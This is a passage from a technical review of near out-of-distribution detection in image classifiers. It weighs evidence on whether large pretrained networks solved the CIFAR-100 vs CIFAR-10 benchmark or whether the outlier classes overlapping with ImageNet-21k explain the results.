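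Fort and colleagues did not claim that this score was the best a person could do, and they noted that the task was easier for people because they had to remember ten classes instead of a hundred. The player is therefore better compared with the network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which scored 98.52%.

The person and the CIFAR-100 network both had an AUROC of about 96%, but the person was well ahead on yes-or-no decisions. A person either clicks an image or leaves it, so the human AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone. The network gives each image a graded score, and turning those scores into yes-or-no answers loses accuracy. For example, at the threshold where it catches 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network also rejects 18.73% of CIFAR-100 images, so the same average is about 88%.

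Fort and colleagues also looked at the CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 network scored as least unusual, and at the CIFAR-100 images with the most similar embeddings. The two least unusual images were labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10, a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Both animals are CIFAR-100 classes. A tractor labelled as a truck was another mistake. The next least unusual images were automobiles and trucks whose nearest neighbours were buses and streetcars. Many of these images are ambiguous to people too, because CIFAR-10's automobile class contains many vans, which also appear in CIFAR-100's bus class, and its truck class overlaps with CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes the classes even harder to tell apart. When house numbers were the outliers, the least unusual images were a 2, a 5 and a 6 in a wiggly typeface, which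 the network placed close to worms, and a digit on a deep blue background, which it placed close to clouds.

From these examples, Fort and colleagues concluded that the overlap between some CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes limits any model on this test. They did not count such examples, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from wrong labels and ambiguous vehicles. Their own few-shot results suggest that the limit is well above 96%, since the same network reached 99.67% with a hundred images of each CIFAR-10 class to learn from. Most of the automobiles and trucks must therefore differ from CIFAR-100's vehicles in ways that a classifier can learn from examples, even if the class names alone don't make the difference clear.

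## The view that pretraining made specialised detectors unnecessary

One reading of these experiments is that near-OOD detection only ever needed better networks, not special methods. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, plain MSP on a fine-tuned ViT beat OpenHybrid, the best specialised detector, by more than six points. Fort and colleagues called the MSP results "surprisingly good" and described their overall improvement as "essentially closing the gap" to ideal performance.

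Fort and colleagues' explanation starts from shortcut learning. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 can lower its training loss with any cue that separates the classes. If a blue background is enough to tell fish from flowers and furniture, the network may confidently label an aeroplane against the sky as a fish, because its training never required it to use shape. Many of the 21,000 or so classes in ImageNet-21k appear against blue, so a network pretrained on them has to encode more than the background. Its embedding can then separate aeroplanes from fish even though the CIFAR-100 labels do not require it. The example is an illustration, and Fort and colleagues did not test the argument.

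If the argument is right, much of the work from 2017 to 2020 compensated for poor embeddings. Contrastive training, for example, encouraged a network to keep information that it didn't need to predict the class labels. A network that already has this information doesn't need such training, so on this view a team that wants a good detector should spend its effort on the classifier.

### Better classifiers as better detectors

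Some of the best evidence for that advice comes from networks with no pretraining. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argued that the more accurately a classifier labels images from its training classes, the better it detects images from other classes. They used the standard open-set tests, which split the classes of a single dataset. For example, a network might train on six of CIFAR-10's classes and then be tested on rejecting images from the other four.

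Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with three different methods on the standard datasets, using five splits of each. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for separating known from unknown classes. The opposite result would have been plausible, because a network that fits its training classes very closely might discard the information that distinguishes a new class.

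Vaze and colleagues then tested how much ordinary improvements in classification could help the simplest detector, MSP. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, its published AUROC was 57.7%. That figure came from networks trained for only 30 epochs, and training for 100 epochs raised it to 68.9%. They then added even longer training, a better learning-rate schedule, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC reached 83.0%.

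The last figure uses a slightly different score, the maximum logit score (MLS), which is the largest logit before the softmax. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, an image with logits of 12 and 6 gets the same top probability, about 99.75%, as one with logits of 7 and 1, but MLS ranks the first image as more familiar. Vaze and colleagues found that training pushes the embeddings of known classes away from zero and leaves those of unknown classes closer to it, so the size of the logits helps distinguish known from unknown classes. The table shows AUROC in per cent. ARPL + CS is a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point representing everything the class is not, and also trains on generated stand-ins for unknown classes.

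| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 88.6 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenHybrid | 94.7 | 95.0 | 79.3 |
| ARPL + CS | 96.7 | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL + CS, better training | 96.8 | 93.9 | 82.5 |
| MSP, better training | 96.0 | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| MLS, better training | 97.1 | 93.6 | 83.0 |

Across the six standard tests, the well-trained MLS baseline and the well-trained version of ARPL + CS differed by 0.03 points on average. Much of the published advantage of specialised methods therefore came from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline. OpenHybrid is an exception on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published scores with their own set-up, which trained for about a tenth as long as the original.

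The link between accuracy and detection also held on larger problems, though less tightly. Vaze and colleagues took classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on 1,000 similar ("hard") and 1,000 dissimilar ("easy") classes from the wider ImageNet collection. Across several families of network, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones, so accuracy accounts for about 77% and 40% of the variation in AUROC (the squared correlations). Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. For ResNets tested on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.97, but there were only four networks.

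On that pair, however, good ordinary training did not match the best specialised detector. A ResNet-50 that Vaze and colleagues trained from scratch scored 77.7% with MLS, and a stronger classifier from other researchers scored 83.2%, against OpenHybrid's 85.6%. The same two classifiers scored only 73.5% and 78.9% on random noise, which should be far easier to reject. High accuracy on CIFAR-100 evidently doesn't guarantee good detection of every kind.

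The theoretical explanation for the correlation is also weaker than the evidence that it exists. Vaze and colleagues note that a classifier trained on unlimited data with the usual loss would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it would correctly classify 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. They reason that more accurate classifiers should be closer to perfect calibration, which would make low confidence a better sign of a new class. But calibration concerns only images from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated network could still be highly confident about images from other classes. In the 2019 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, pretraining made the CIFAR-100 network far better calibrated but no better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

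Vaze and colleagues' subtitle asks whether a good closed-set classifier (one trained only to tell its own classes apart) is all you need, and they conclude only that they cannot reject the idea. They also noticed that the trend looked weaker at very high accuracies, possibly because AUROC was already near its ceiling.

### Reliability from a single pretrained model

In *Plex* (2022), Tran, Liu and colleagues extended the argument from detection to reliability in general. Two of them, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, were also Fort's co-authors. They objected that research on open set recognition had produced methods that improve only that task, often while making performance on others worse. They wanted one pretrained network whose ordinary output probabilities would work for every task, without a custom score or tuning for each one. They used 40 datasets to test ten types of task, including calibration,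 referring doubtful cases to a person and learning from a few examples.

Tran and colleagues' image model, ViT-Plex, is a Vision Transformer that adds a low-compute approximation to averaging several networks and a final layer that allows for labels being less certain on some images than on others. They pretrained most versions on JFT, a collection of web images with up to 4 billion examples, and a few on ImageNet-21k. The AUROCs in the table are percentages, and all use plain MSP.

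| Network | Parameters | Pretraining data | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plex, small | 22 million | JFT | 86.4 | 95.7 |
| Plex, base | 87 million | JFT | 90.6 | 97.5 |
| Plex, large | 325 million | JFT | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Plex, large | 325 million | ImageNet-21k | 93.4 | 98.3 |
| Plain ViT, large | 325 million | JFT | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Plain ViT, large | 325 million | ImageNet-21k | 92.4 | 98.1 |

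The best MSP result, 95.4%, is less than a point below the 96.2% that Fort and colleagues needed the Mahalanobis score to reach. This is good evidence that the choice of score matters little when the network is strong enough. Most of the improvement came from model size, as going from the small to the large Plex cut the error on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 from 13.6% to 4.6%.

The two additions, which came from outside OOD research, still cut the large network's error from 7.1% to 4.6%. Adding only the final layer that models label uncertainty, during fine-tuning, cut it to 5.2%. Tran and colleagues also tried a final layer designed to make a network less certain about images far from its training data, which is close to what a specialised detector does. That layer gave 92.7%, slightly worse than the plain network's 92.9%.

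Tran and colleagues also compared results on each task with the loss on held-out pretraining data. They report a correlation of 0.99 between open set AUROC and predictive performance, and suggest that good prediction may matter more for this task than good uncertainty estimates. But larger networks tend to do better at both, so we cannot infer from the correlation that one causes the other.

Pretraining did not help diagnose diabetic eye disease from retina scans, where the large Plex reached 90.0% accuracy and the best single ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 90.9%. Tran and colleagues suggest that the scans are too unlike the web images used for pretraining. This experiment tested classification, not OOD detection. But on this view good detection comes from general features, so pretraining is unlikely to improve detection where those features don't help the classifier.

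The clearest statements of the view date from 2021 and 2022, and researchers have since acted on it only in part. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys work that uses CLIP and similar networks. It reports that research had largely stopped on one related task, in which all normal images form a single class, because scores on the usual CIFAR and ImageNet-30 tests had reached about 99%, though it suggests that harder datasets could revive the task. OOD detection for classifiers with many classes remained active, with 13 papers at leading conferences and journals by June 2024, and researchers moved to harder tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability much as Tran and colleagues did, as accurate and consistent performance even when the data change,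 and still treats OOD detection as a separate topic within that goal.

### Accuracy, architecture and data as causes

In Fort and colleagues' experiments, higher classification accuracy doesn't explain why pretrained networks detect outliers well. BiT R101x3, the large ResNet, was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, but its AUROC was more than five points lower. Fort and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning one ViT-B/16 early, when its accuracy was 88.71%. That network made a third more classification errors than BiT R101x3, but its AUROC was three points higher, at 93.05%.

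Within one family of networks, accuracy is a good guide to near-out-of-distribution detection. The larger BiT network was 4.5 points more accurate than the smaller one, and its AUROC was 8.4 points higher. Finishing the fine-tuning raised the ViT's accuracy by about two points and its AUROC by about two and a half. Vaze and colleagues also found near-perfect correlations between accuracy and AUROC among ResNets. However, it seems that networks of different designs can have different AUROCs at the same accuracy.

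MLP-Mixer nearly matched the ViT without using attention, so attention isn't necessary. Convolutions aren't harmful in themselves either, since the ResNet-ViT hybrid did best. ViT, MLP-Mixer and the hybrid all have layers that combine information from every part of the picture at once, while a ResNet's filters each cover a small area. That might be the relevant difference, but the networks also differ in size and training, and no experiment here isolates its effect.

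The pretraining data clearly matter, but their labels made a bigger difference than their size. For the large plain ViT, moving from ImageNet-21k to the larger JFT raised MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 by only half a point. Fort and colleagues compared a ViT pretrained with labels to one pretrained without them, stopping the first early so that its accuracy was close to the second's 88.95%. The ViT pretrained with labels was ahead by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and by 7.6 with MSP.

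Broad pretraining alone is not enough. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, with no fine-tuning, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 69.49%. MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network did better in 2020. CLIP's much higher score of 94.68% also required the names of the outlier classes.

Vaze and colleagues raised another possible cause, which is overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes. On their ImageNet tests, the ViT detected new classes better than its accuracy predicted, but its pretraining had included some of the classes they used as unseen. The same concern applies to ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10. Overlap could explain part of the gain that all the pretrained networks share, but not why ViT beat BiT, since both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Fort and colleagues' paper also includes no ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, so their results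 don't show how well the architecture would do without pretraining.

### What an AUROC of 96% means in use

A classifier in use would normally see a far smaller share of outliers than the CIFAR tests contain. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD and a team sets the threshold to catch 95% of these. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the hybrid network wrongly flags 18.73% of ID images at that threshold (its FPR95). At that rate, out of 10,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and about 1,850 of the 9,900 ID images. Only about 1 in 20 flagged inputs would be OOD, and someone would have to check nearly a fifth of all inputs.

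The table repeats the calculation for other results from the same hybrid design. In each row the detector catches 95 of the 100 outliers.

| Test | Score | FPR95 (ID images flagged) | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 18.73% | 1,854 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | MSP | 37.73% | 3,735 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | Mahalanobis | 8.42% | 834 | 10.2% |
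| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 6.89% | 682 | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 vs textures | Mahalanobis | 0.05% | 5 | 95.0% |

MSP, whose success is the most striking evidence for the view, produces twice as many false alarms as the Mahalanobis score on the main test. The problem looks solved only in the textures row. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many inputs are OOD. About five alarms in six are correct when half the images are OOD, as in the benchmark, but only half are correct when roughly one input in six is OOD.

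Someone who holds the view can answer that it was always a comparison with specialised detectors, and that these were much worse. Zhang and colleagues' 85.6% for OpenHybrid comes without an FPR95, but AUROC gives a rough estimate if the scores of ID and OOD images follow two bell curves of equal width:

$$\text{FPR95}\approx\Phi\left(1.645-\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and 1.645 is the point with 95% of the curve below it. For the hybrid's AUROC of 96.23%, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 19.2%, close to the measured 18.73%. For OpenHybrid it gives about 56%, or about 5,500 false alarms in the same 10,000 inputs. On this estimate, pretraining removed about two thirds of the false alarms, and no specialised detector had come close to that reduction.

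Human performance also supports the view. The person who took Fort and colleagues' test averaged about 96% accuracy. If the errors split evenly between the two datasets, that person would raise about 400 false alarms and 96 correct ones in this setting. When outliers are this rare, even a detector much better than the hybrid gives mostly false alarms.

For safety-critical uses, Fort and colleagues propose few-shot outlier exposure, which raised the AUROC to 98.70% with one image per CIFAR-10 class and to 99.46% with ten. They don't report FPR95, but the formula suggests about 660 false alarms with one image per class and 250 with ten. The formula is less reliable at such high scores, where a few unusual images can change the result.

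That would be a large improvement, although false alarms would still outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. The improvement also applies only to kinds of outlier the team has already seen. For the first example of a new kind, the relevant figure is still 18.73%.

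## The view that only the benchmark was solved, because the outlier classes were in the pretraining data

CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 measures whether a classifier can reject photographs of airplanes, birds, trucks and seven other kinds of object. The networks that did best on it in 2021 had first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has labels for many kinds of airplane, bird and truck. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues counted more than 1,000 ImageNet-21k classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, and objected that the result therefore doesn't show how well Vision Transformers detect objects that are new to them. The paper first appeared in 2019, and they added this objection in the version presented at ICML in 2022. In their ICML slides, they called the CIFAR test "invalid" for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

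CIFAR-10's ten classes overlap with more than 1,000 of ImageNet-21k's 21,843 classes, or about 5%, because ImageNet-21k's classes are much narrower. ImageNet-21k takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so a single CIFAR-10 class such as "bird" or "dog" corresponds to many ImageNet-21k classes for individual species or breeds.

### How overlap could help a detector

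During pretraining, a network is trained to give fire engines, garbage trucks and school buses different labels, so it learns to place their embeddings apart. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 then replaces the final layer and gathers the embeddings of each known class into a cluster. CIFAR-100 has a class for buses but none for large trucks. Fine-tuning doesn't train the network to move trucks towards the bus cluster, so the distance that pretraining put between them may survive. If it does, the Mahalanobis score flags the truck as an outlier. A vehicle that no pretraining label had separated from a bus would lack this initial distance.

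On this account, pretraining on ImageNet-21k is a hidden form of outlier exposure. It is weaker than the few-shot version that Fort and colleagues tested, because the training labels don't identify which of the 21,000 classes will later count as outliers, but it uses far more images of the outlier classes.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because BiT's pretraining data had it too and BiT did much worse than ViT. The Wide ResNet in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2019 pretraining experiments had also trained on classes related to CIFAR-10, and pretraining didn't raise its AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. If overlap helps, it helps only networks that can exploit it. The ViT might still have fallen well short of 96% without it.

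### MaxLogit

To test the objection, Hendrycks and colleagues needed a classifier with thousands of classes, but MSP works badly with that many. When many classes look alike, the softmax divides the probability among them, so an ordinary photograph of a dog can get a low top probability just because its breed is unclear. Their alternative, MaxLogit, is the maximum logit score that Vaze and colleagues also used.

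A classifier with 1,000 classes might give a familiar dog a logit of 15 for each of four similar breeds and 0 for every other class, so its top probability is 25%. It might give an unfamiliar object a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest, so its top probability is 75%. MSP would then rank the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog, while MaxLogit would compare 15 with 8 and rank them correctly.

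With few classes, the choice between MSP and MaxLogit hardly matters. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, MaxLogit raised the average from about 85% to 87%. For one trained on the 365 scene types in Places365, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of the gain on Places365 came from one set of artificially generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 other types of scene, the nearest outliers in that experiment, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

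### The Species dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues then built a set of outliers from species that are not in ImageNet-21k, using photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post pictures of wildlife. A program discarded the lowest-quality images, and paid workers flagged poor or irrelevant ones among the rest. The resulting dataset, Species, has 714,379 images of 1,316 species in ten groups. iNaturalist has no images of more than half of all known species, so new species for such datasets are unlikely to run out soon.

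They tested three networks, all trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k: a ResNet variant called TResNet-M, a ViT-B/16 and an MLP-Mixer. Held-out ImageNet-21k images were the in-distribution data, and the Species photographs were the out-of-distribution data. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the ResNet and the ViT.

| Outliers | Species | ResNet, MSP | ViT, MSP | ResNet, MaxLogit | ViT, MaxLogit |
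|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 79 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| Arachnids | 48 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| Fish | 208 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Fungi | 202 | 66.0 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Insects | 189 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 52.8 |
| Mammals | 96 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Microorganisms | 61 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Mollusks | 211 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 |
| Plants | 176 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
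| Protozoa | 46 | 72.9 | 71.8 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| Mean of the ten groups | | 54.6 | 53.7 | 63.2 | 61.9 |

The MLP-Mixer averaged 54.7% with MSP and 62.5% with MaxLogit. MSP did little better than guessing on any of the three models. On six of the ten groups, the ResNet and the ViT both scored below 50%, so they tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar animals than about images of their own classes. MaxLogit added about eight points on average. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it beat MSP on every group, but for mammals it was slightly worse on the ViT and almost two points worse on the MLP-Mixer.

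They concluded that, contrary to Fort and colleagues, larger Vision Transformers don't make OOD detection trivial. The ViT did no better than the ResNet, and both scored well below 96%.

### What else Species changed

Removing the overlap was only one of several differences between the Species test and the 2021 experiments. In the 2021 experiments, a network trained on some 21,000 classes served as a classifier for 100 of them or for similar ones, so it could use what it had learned about the rest to recognise outliers. In the Species test, the known classes are all the classes the network was trained on. All three networks also had the same training, so the test doesn't compare different amounts of pretraining and can't show what pretraining contributes.

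The outlier classes in this task are also much closer to the in-distribution classes than in CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. A classifier for ImageNet-21k is trained on many kinds of frogs, spiders and fish, and has to detect when a frog is of a different kind, which few people could do without a field guide.

Hendrycks and colleagues also did no fine-tuning. In Fort and colleagues' plots of the ViT's embeddings, automobiles lay far from the CIFAR-100 classes only after fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out the Mahalanobis score, which gave the best results in 2021, because the calculation broke down with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The score requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which contains enormous numbers when embeddings hardly vary in some directions. The problem was avoidable, because Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, computed the score for a wide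 range of classifiers with the same 1,000 classes. The missing score can't account for the whole difference, though, since the ViT reached about 92% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 with plain MSP.

Species also has an overlap problem of its own. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random Species images and found that 57.0% of those they could judge contained an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-21k includes those classes, so more than half of the supposed outliers might count as ID for the networks in the table. Suppose such images score exactly like ordinary ID images. A perfect detector would then have an AUROC of

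$$0.43\times 100\%+0.57\times 50\%=71.5\%$$

and the ViT's 61.9% with MaxLogit would correspond to about 78% on the clean images. This correction is rough and may well be too generous. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the fungi largely coincide with the ImageNet class "mushroom", yet fungi were among the easier groups for the networks to reject. The networks evidently did not find those mushrooms as familiar as the ones they had trained on. The 57% also comes from a sample of the whole dataset, in which fungi are the largest group, while the table gives each group equal weight.

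The Species results therefore weaken the broader claim, which some readers took from the 2021 result, that a large pretrained transformer can recognise novelty of any kind. The simple scores in this experiment mostly fail when the novelty lies outside everything the network has learned. The Species results don't refute the 2021 result itself, and they don't show how far the ViT's score on the CIFAR pair would fall without the overlap.

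### Outlier classes with and without overlap

A better test would keep the pretraining, the fine-tuning and the limited set of known classes, and vary only whether the pretraining data included the outlier class. Bitterwolf and colleagues came close to this with NINCO, a collection of 64 outlier classes for ImageNet classifiers whose images they checked one by one for known objects. With help from a ViT that classifies all of ImageNet-21k, they sorted the outlier classes into those that also exist in ImageNet-21k and those that don't. They don't say which of the two groups has 55 classes and which has nine, but the overall averages they report are only consistent with the nine being the classes without overlap.

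They then compared ImageNet classifiers with and without prior training on ImageNet-21k. They measured FPR95, the share of outliers a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. For a ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score, pretraining cut FPR95 from 60.6% to 26.8% on the outlier classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and from 56.6% to 31.7% on the nine that don't. The reduction on the nine classes missing from the pretraining data was therefore about three quarters as large, at 25 points compared with 34.

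The results for other networks are less clear. The table compares six networks with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. Each figure is the drop in FPR95 with pretraining, in percentage points, so a negative figure means that pretraining made detection worse.

| Network | MSP, no overlap | MSP, overlap | Mahalanobis, no overlap | Mahalanobis, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
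| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| Swin V2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B (384 pixels) | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT3-B (224 pixels) | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| Average | 7.5 | 14.2 | 17.7 | 10.4 |

With MSP, pretraining helped every network more on the classes with overlap, about twice as much on average, as the objection predicts. With the Mahalanobis score, five of the six networks gained more on the classes without overlap, the exception being the ViT. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that they saw no substantial difference between the two groups. That is a fair reading of their figures for the Mahalanobis score, but overlap may well account for a good part of what pretraining adds to MSP.

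They also urge caution about the split, because the groups differ in size and difficulty. Difficulty affects even networks that never saw ImageNet-21k. With MSP, for example, a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet accepted 74.1% of the outliers from the nine classes and 63.2% of the others. The six rows also aren't independent evidence, because every network was tested on the same nine classes, and a single odd class could shift the average by several points.

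A detector can miss an outlier class even when that class was in the pretraining data, as happened with the Galápagos fur seal in NINCO. The fur seal looks much like a sea lion, which is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. "Fur seal" is a class in ImageNet-21k, and a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k classification correctly labels 92% of the fur seal images and mislabels only 6% as sea lions. Yet the pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis score, the best detector in the study overall, accepted 98% of the fur seals as ID. The network probably learned the difference in pretraining, but the detector built on the fine-tuned network did not use it. Classifying ImageNet does not require telling fur seals from other seals, so fine-tuning may have discarded that distinction.

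### Pretraining without labels

If overlap helps because pretraining labels separate trucks from buses, then a network pretrained without labels should lose much of the benefit. Fort and colleagues compared ViTs pretrained with and without labels, which bears on this, although they designed the comparison to measure the value of labels in general. The ViT without labels was pretrained with DINO, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Its pretraining images include trucks and buses, but without labels to distinguish them.

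| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 88.95 | 88.78 | 81.25 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with labels, stopped early | 88.71 | 93.05 | 88.82 |

With the Mahalanobis score, the DINO network still beat OpenHybrid, the best specialised detector, by about three points, so labels for the outlier classes aren't necessary for a good result. With MSP, it scored four points below OpenHybrid. Labels made more difference to MSP than to the Mahalanobis score, as in the NINCO averages, though two networks are weak evidence.

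The comparison with DINO can't show which labels mattered. Labels for trucks might have helped because trucks were the test outliers, or learning 21,000 labels of any kind might teach a network to organise its embedding by type of object, which would help even with objects that never had a label. Using DINO also didn't remove the overlap, because its training data still included pictures of trucks and birds.

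The two networks also may not have been trained on the same images. Fort and colleagues state that the DINO network was trained on ImageNet-21k, but they took it from another group's public release. If that release used the 1,000-class ImageNet instead, the DINO network was trained on fewer images and fewer overlapping classes, and the 4.3-point gap would reflect those differences as well as the effect of labels.

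### CLIP and the names of the classes

CLIP provides another way to examine this view, because its pretraining surely covered the outlier classes and a researcher can choose whether to use that knowledge. One of its two networks turns a picture into an embedding, the other does the same for a piece of text, and training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar. CLIP can then classify pictures without fine-tuning. The user supplies a list of candidate names, computes the similarity between the picture and each name, and applies the softmax to the similarities.

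Fort and colleagues used CLIP as a detector in two ways. In the simpler one, they gave it only the names of the known classes. In the other, they added the names of the outlier classes and used the total probability of the known names as the detection score. This resembles few-shot outlier exposure, but with class names instead of images. The AUROCs are percentages.

| Test | Names of known classes only | Names of outliers added |
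|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | 96.90 | 99.95 |

For house numbers, the only added name was "number". The two CIFAR results with added names are identical because both directions use the same 110 names. An image's total probability for the known classes in one direction is one minus its total in the other, so swapping the datasets' roles reverses the ranking.

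CLIP had almost certainly seen an enormous number of trucks, cats and birds in pretraining, yet it scored only 69.49% without the names of the outlier classes, which is evidence against a strong version of the objection. Adding those ten words raised its score to 94.68%, so CLIP did have the relevant knowledge and could use it once told what to reject. The ViT reached 96% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which gives no such hint. The two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle how much of the ViT's score came from prior knowledge of classes such as trucks.

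In place of the outlier names, Fort and colleagues also tried adding "the opposite of" followed by each known name, which requires no information about the outliers. The AUROC was 61.37% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and 71.89% with CIFAR-10, in both cases worse than using the known names alone.

### Unseen by the classifier and unseen by the network

Someone can accept every fact in the objection and still deny that it invalidates the test. The person who took Fort and colleagues' human test had never looked at the CIFAR training images but had seen buses, trucks and horses before. Fort and colleagues remarked that this familiarity resembles what a large transformer gains from broad pretraining. Nobody would call the human score invalid because of it, since people do the task by recognizing a truck and knowing that "truck" is not on the list of inlier classes.

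The disagreement is partly about the word "unseen". Let $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}$ be the classes that the classifier can name and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{pre}}$ the classes in the pretraining data. An outlier class $y$ is unseen by the classifier if

$$y\notin\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}$$

and unseen by the network if

$$y\notin\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}\cup\mathcal{Y}_{\text{pre}}.$$

The usual definition of OOD detection requires only that the outlier classes not be among those the classifier is trained to recognize, and CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 meets that requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues want evidence about outliers the network has not seen even in pretraining, and this test does not provide it.

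Which definition matters depends on the use. Users of an app that identifies garden birds from photographs will also photograph cats, cars and shoes, all of which are common in large image collections. It helps the app if its network has seen such images in pretraining, and the CIFAR result is a reasonable guide to how well it will detect them. Hendrycks and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as detecting new microorganisms. No labelled collection can contain an organism that nobody has discovered, so a good score on trucks and birds is weak evidence that a network would detect one.

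The 96% human score on CIFAR does not measure how well people notice things that are new to them, because an adult would recognise everything in the dataset. A fair human counterpart to Species would ask people to tell unfamiliar beetles from the beetles they know, and most would probably do poorly.

Fort and colleagues tested one case, the DNA benchmark, in which the network had not seen the outliers. Their pretrained transformer still beat the convolutional network by almost 13 points. Pretraining therefore seems able to help without class overlap, although part of the gain may come from the transformer architecture.

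### Removing the overlapping classes

The direct way to settle the dispute is to delete the overlapping classes from the pretraining data and train again. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2019 with the 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, but they did not test OOD detection. Accuracy on images with adversarial distortions fell by 1.04 points. When class sizes were unequal, the error rate rose by 2.1 points, compared with a 12.6-point gap between pretraining and SMOTE, a method designed for that problem. When some training labels were wrong, the network did slightly better without the overlapping classes, with an error measure of 14.5% compared with 15.9% with all classes.

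Those results suggest that pretraining can help with a class it never included. But the deleted classes resembled the ones the network then learned to name, whereas the objection concerns classes it must later reject. A network can make up for a missing known class during fine-tuning, when it sees thousands of examples of that class, but fine-tuning includes no examples of the outlier classes.

The same study came nearest to the right test with Tiny ImageNet. The pretraining data lacked the known classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that none of the outlier sets included images from that data. Pretraining gave no benefit when other ImageNet-21k classes were the outliers. But it also gave that kind of network no benefit on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, where the overlap was present, so these results can't show what overlap contributes.

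A decisive version would use a ViT and four training runs. One ViT would pretrain on all of ImageNet-21k. Another would do so without the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. A control would lose the same number of images from unrelated classes, because a smaller pretraining set might hurt by itself. The last would have no pretraining, a baseline that Fort and colleagues' experiments lack. After identical fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the share of the pretraining gain that depends on overlap would be

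$$\text{share}=\frac{A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

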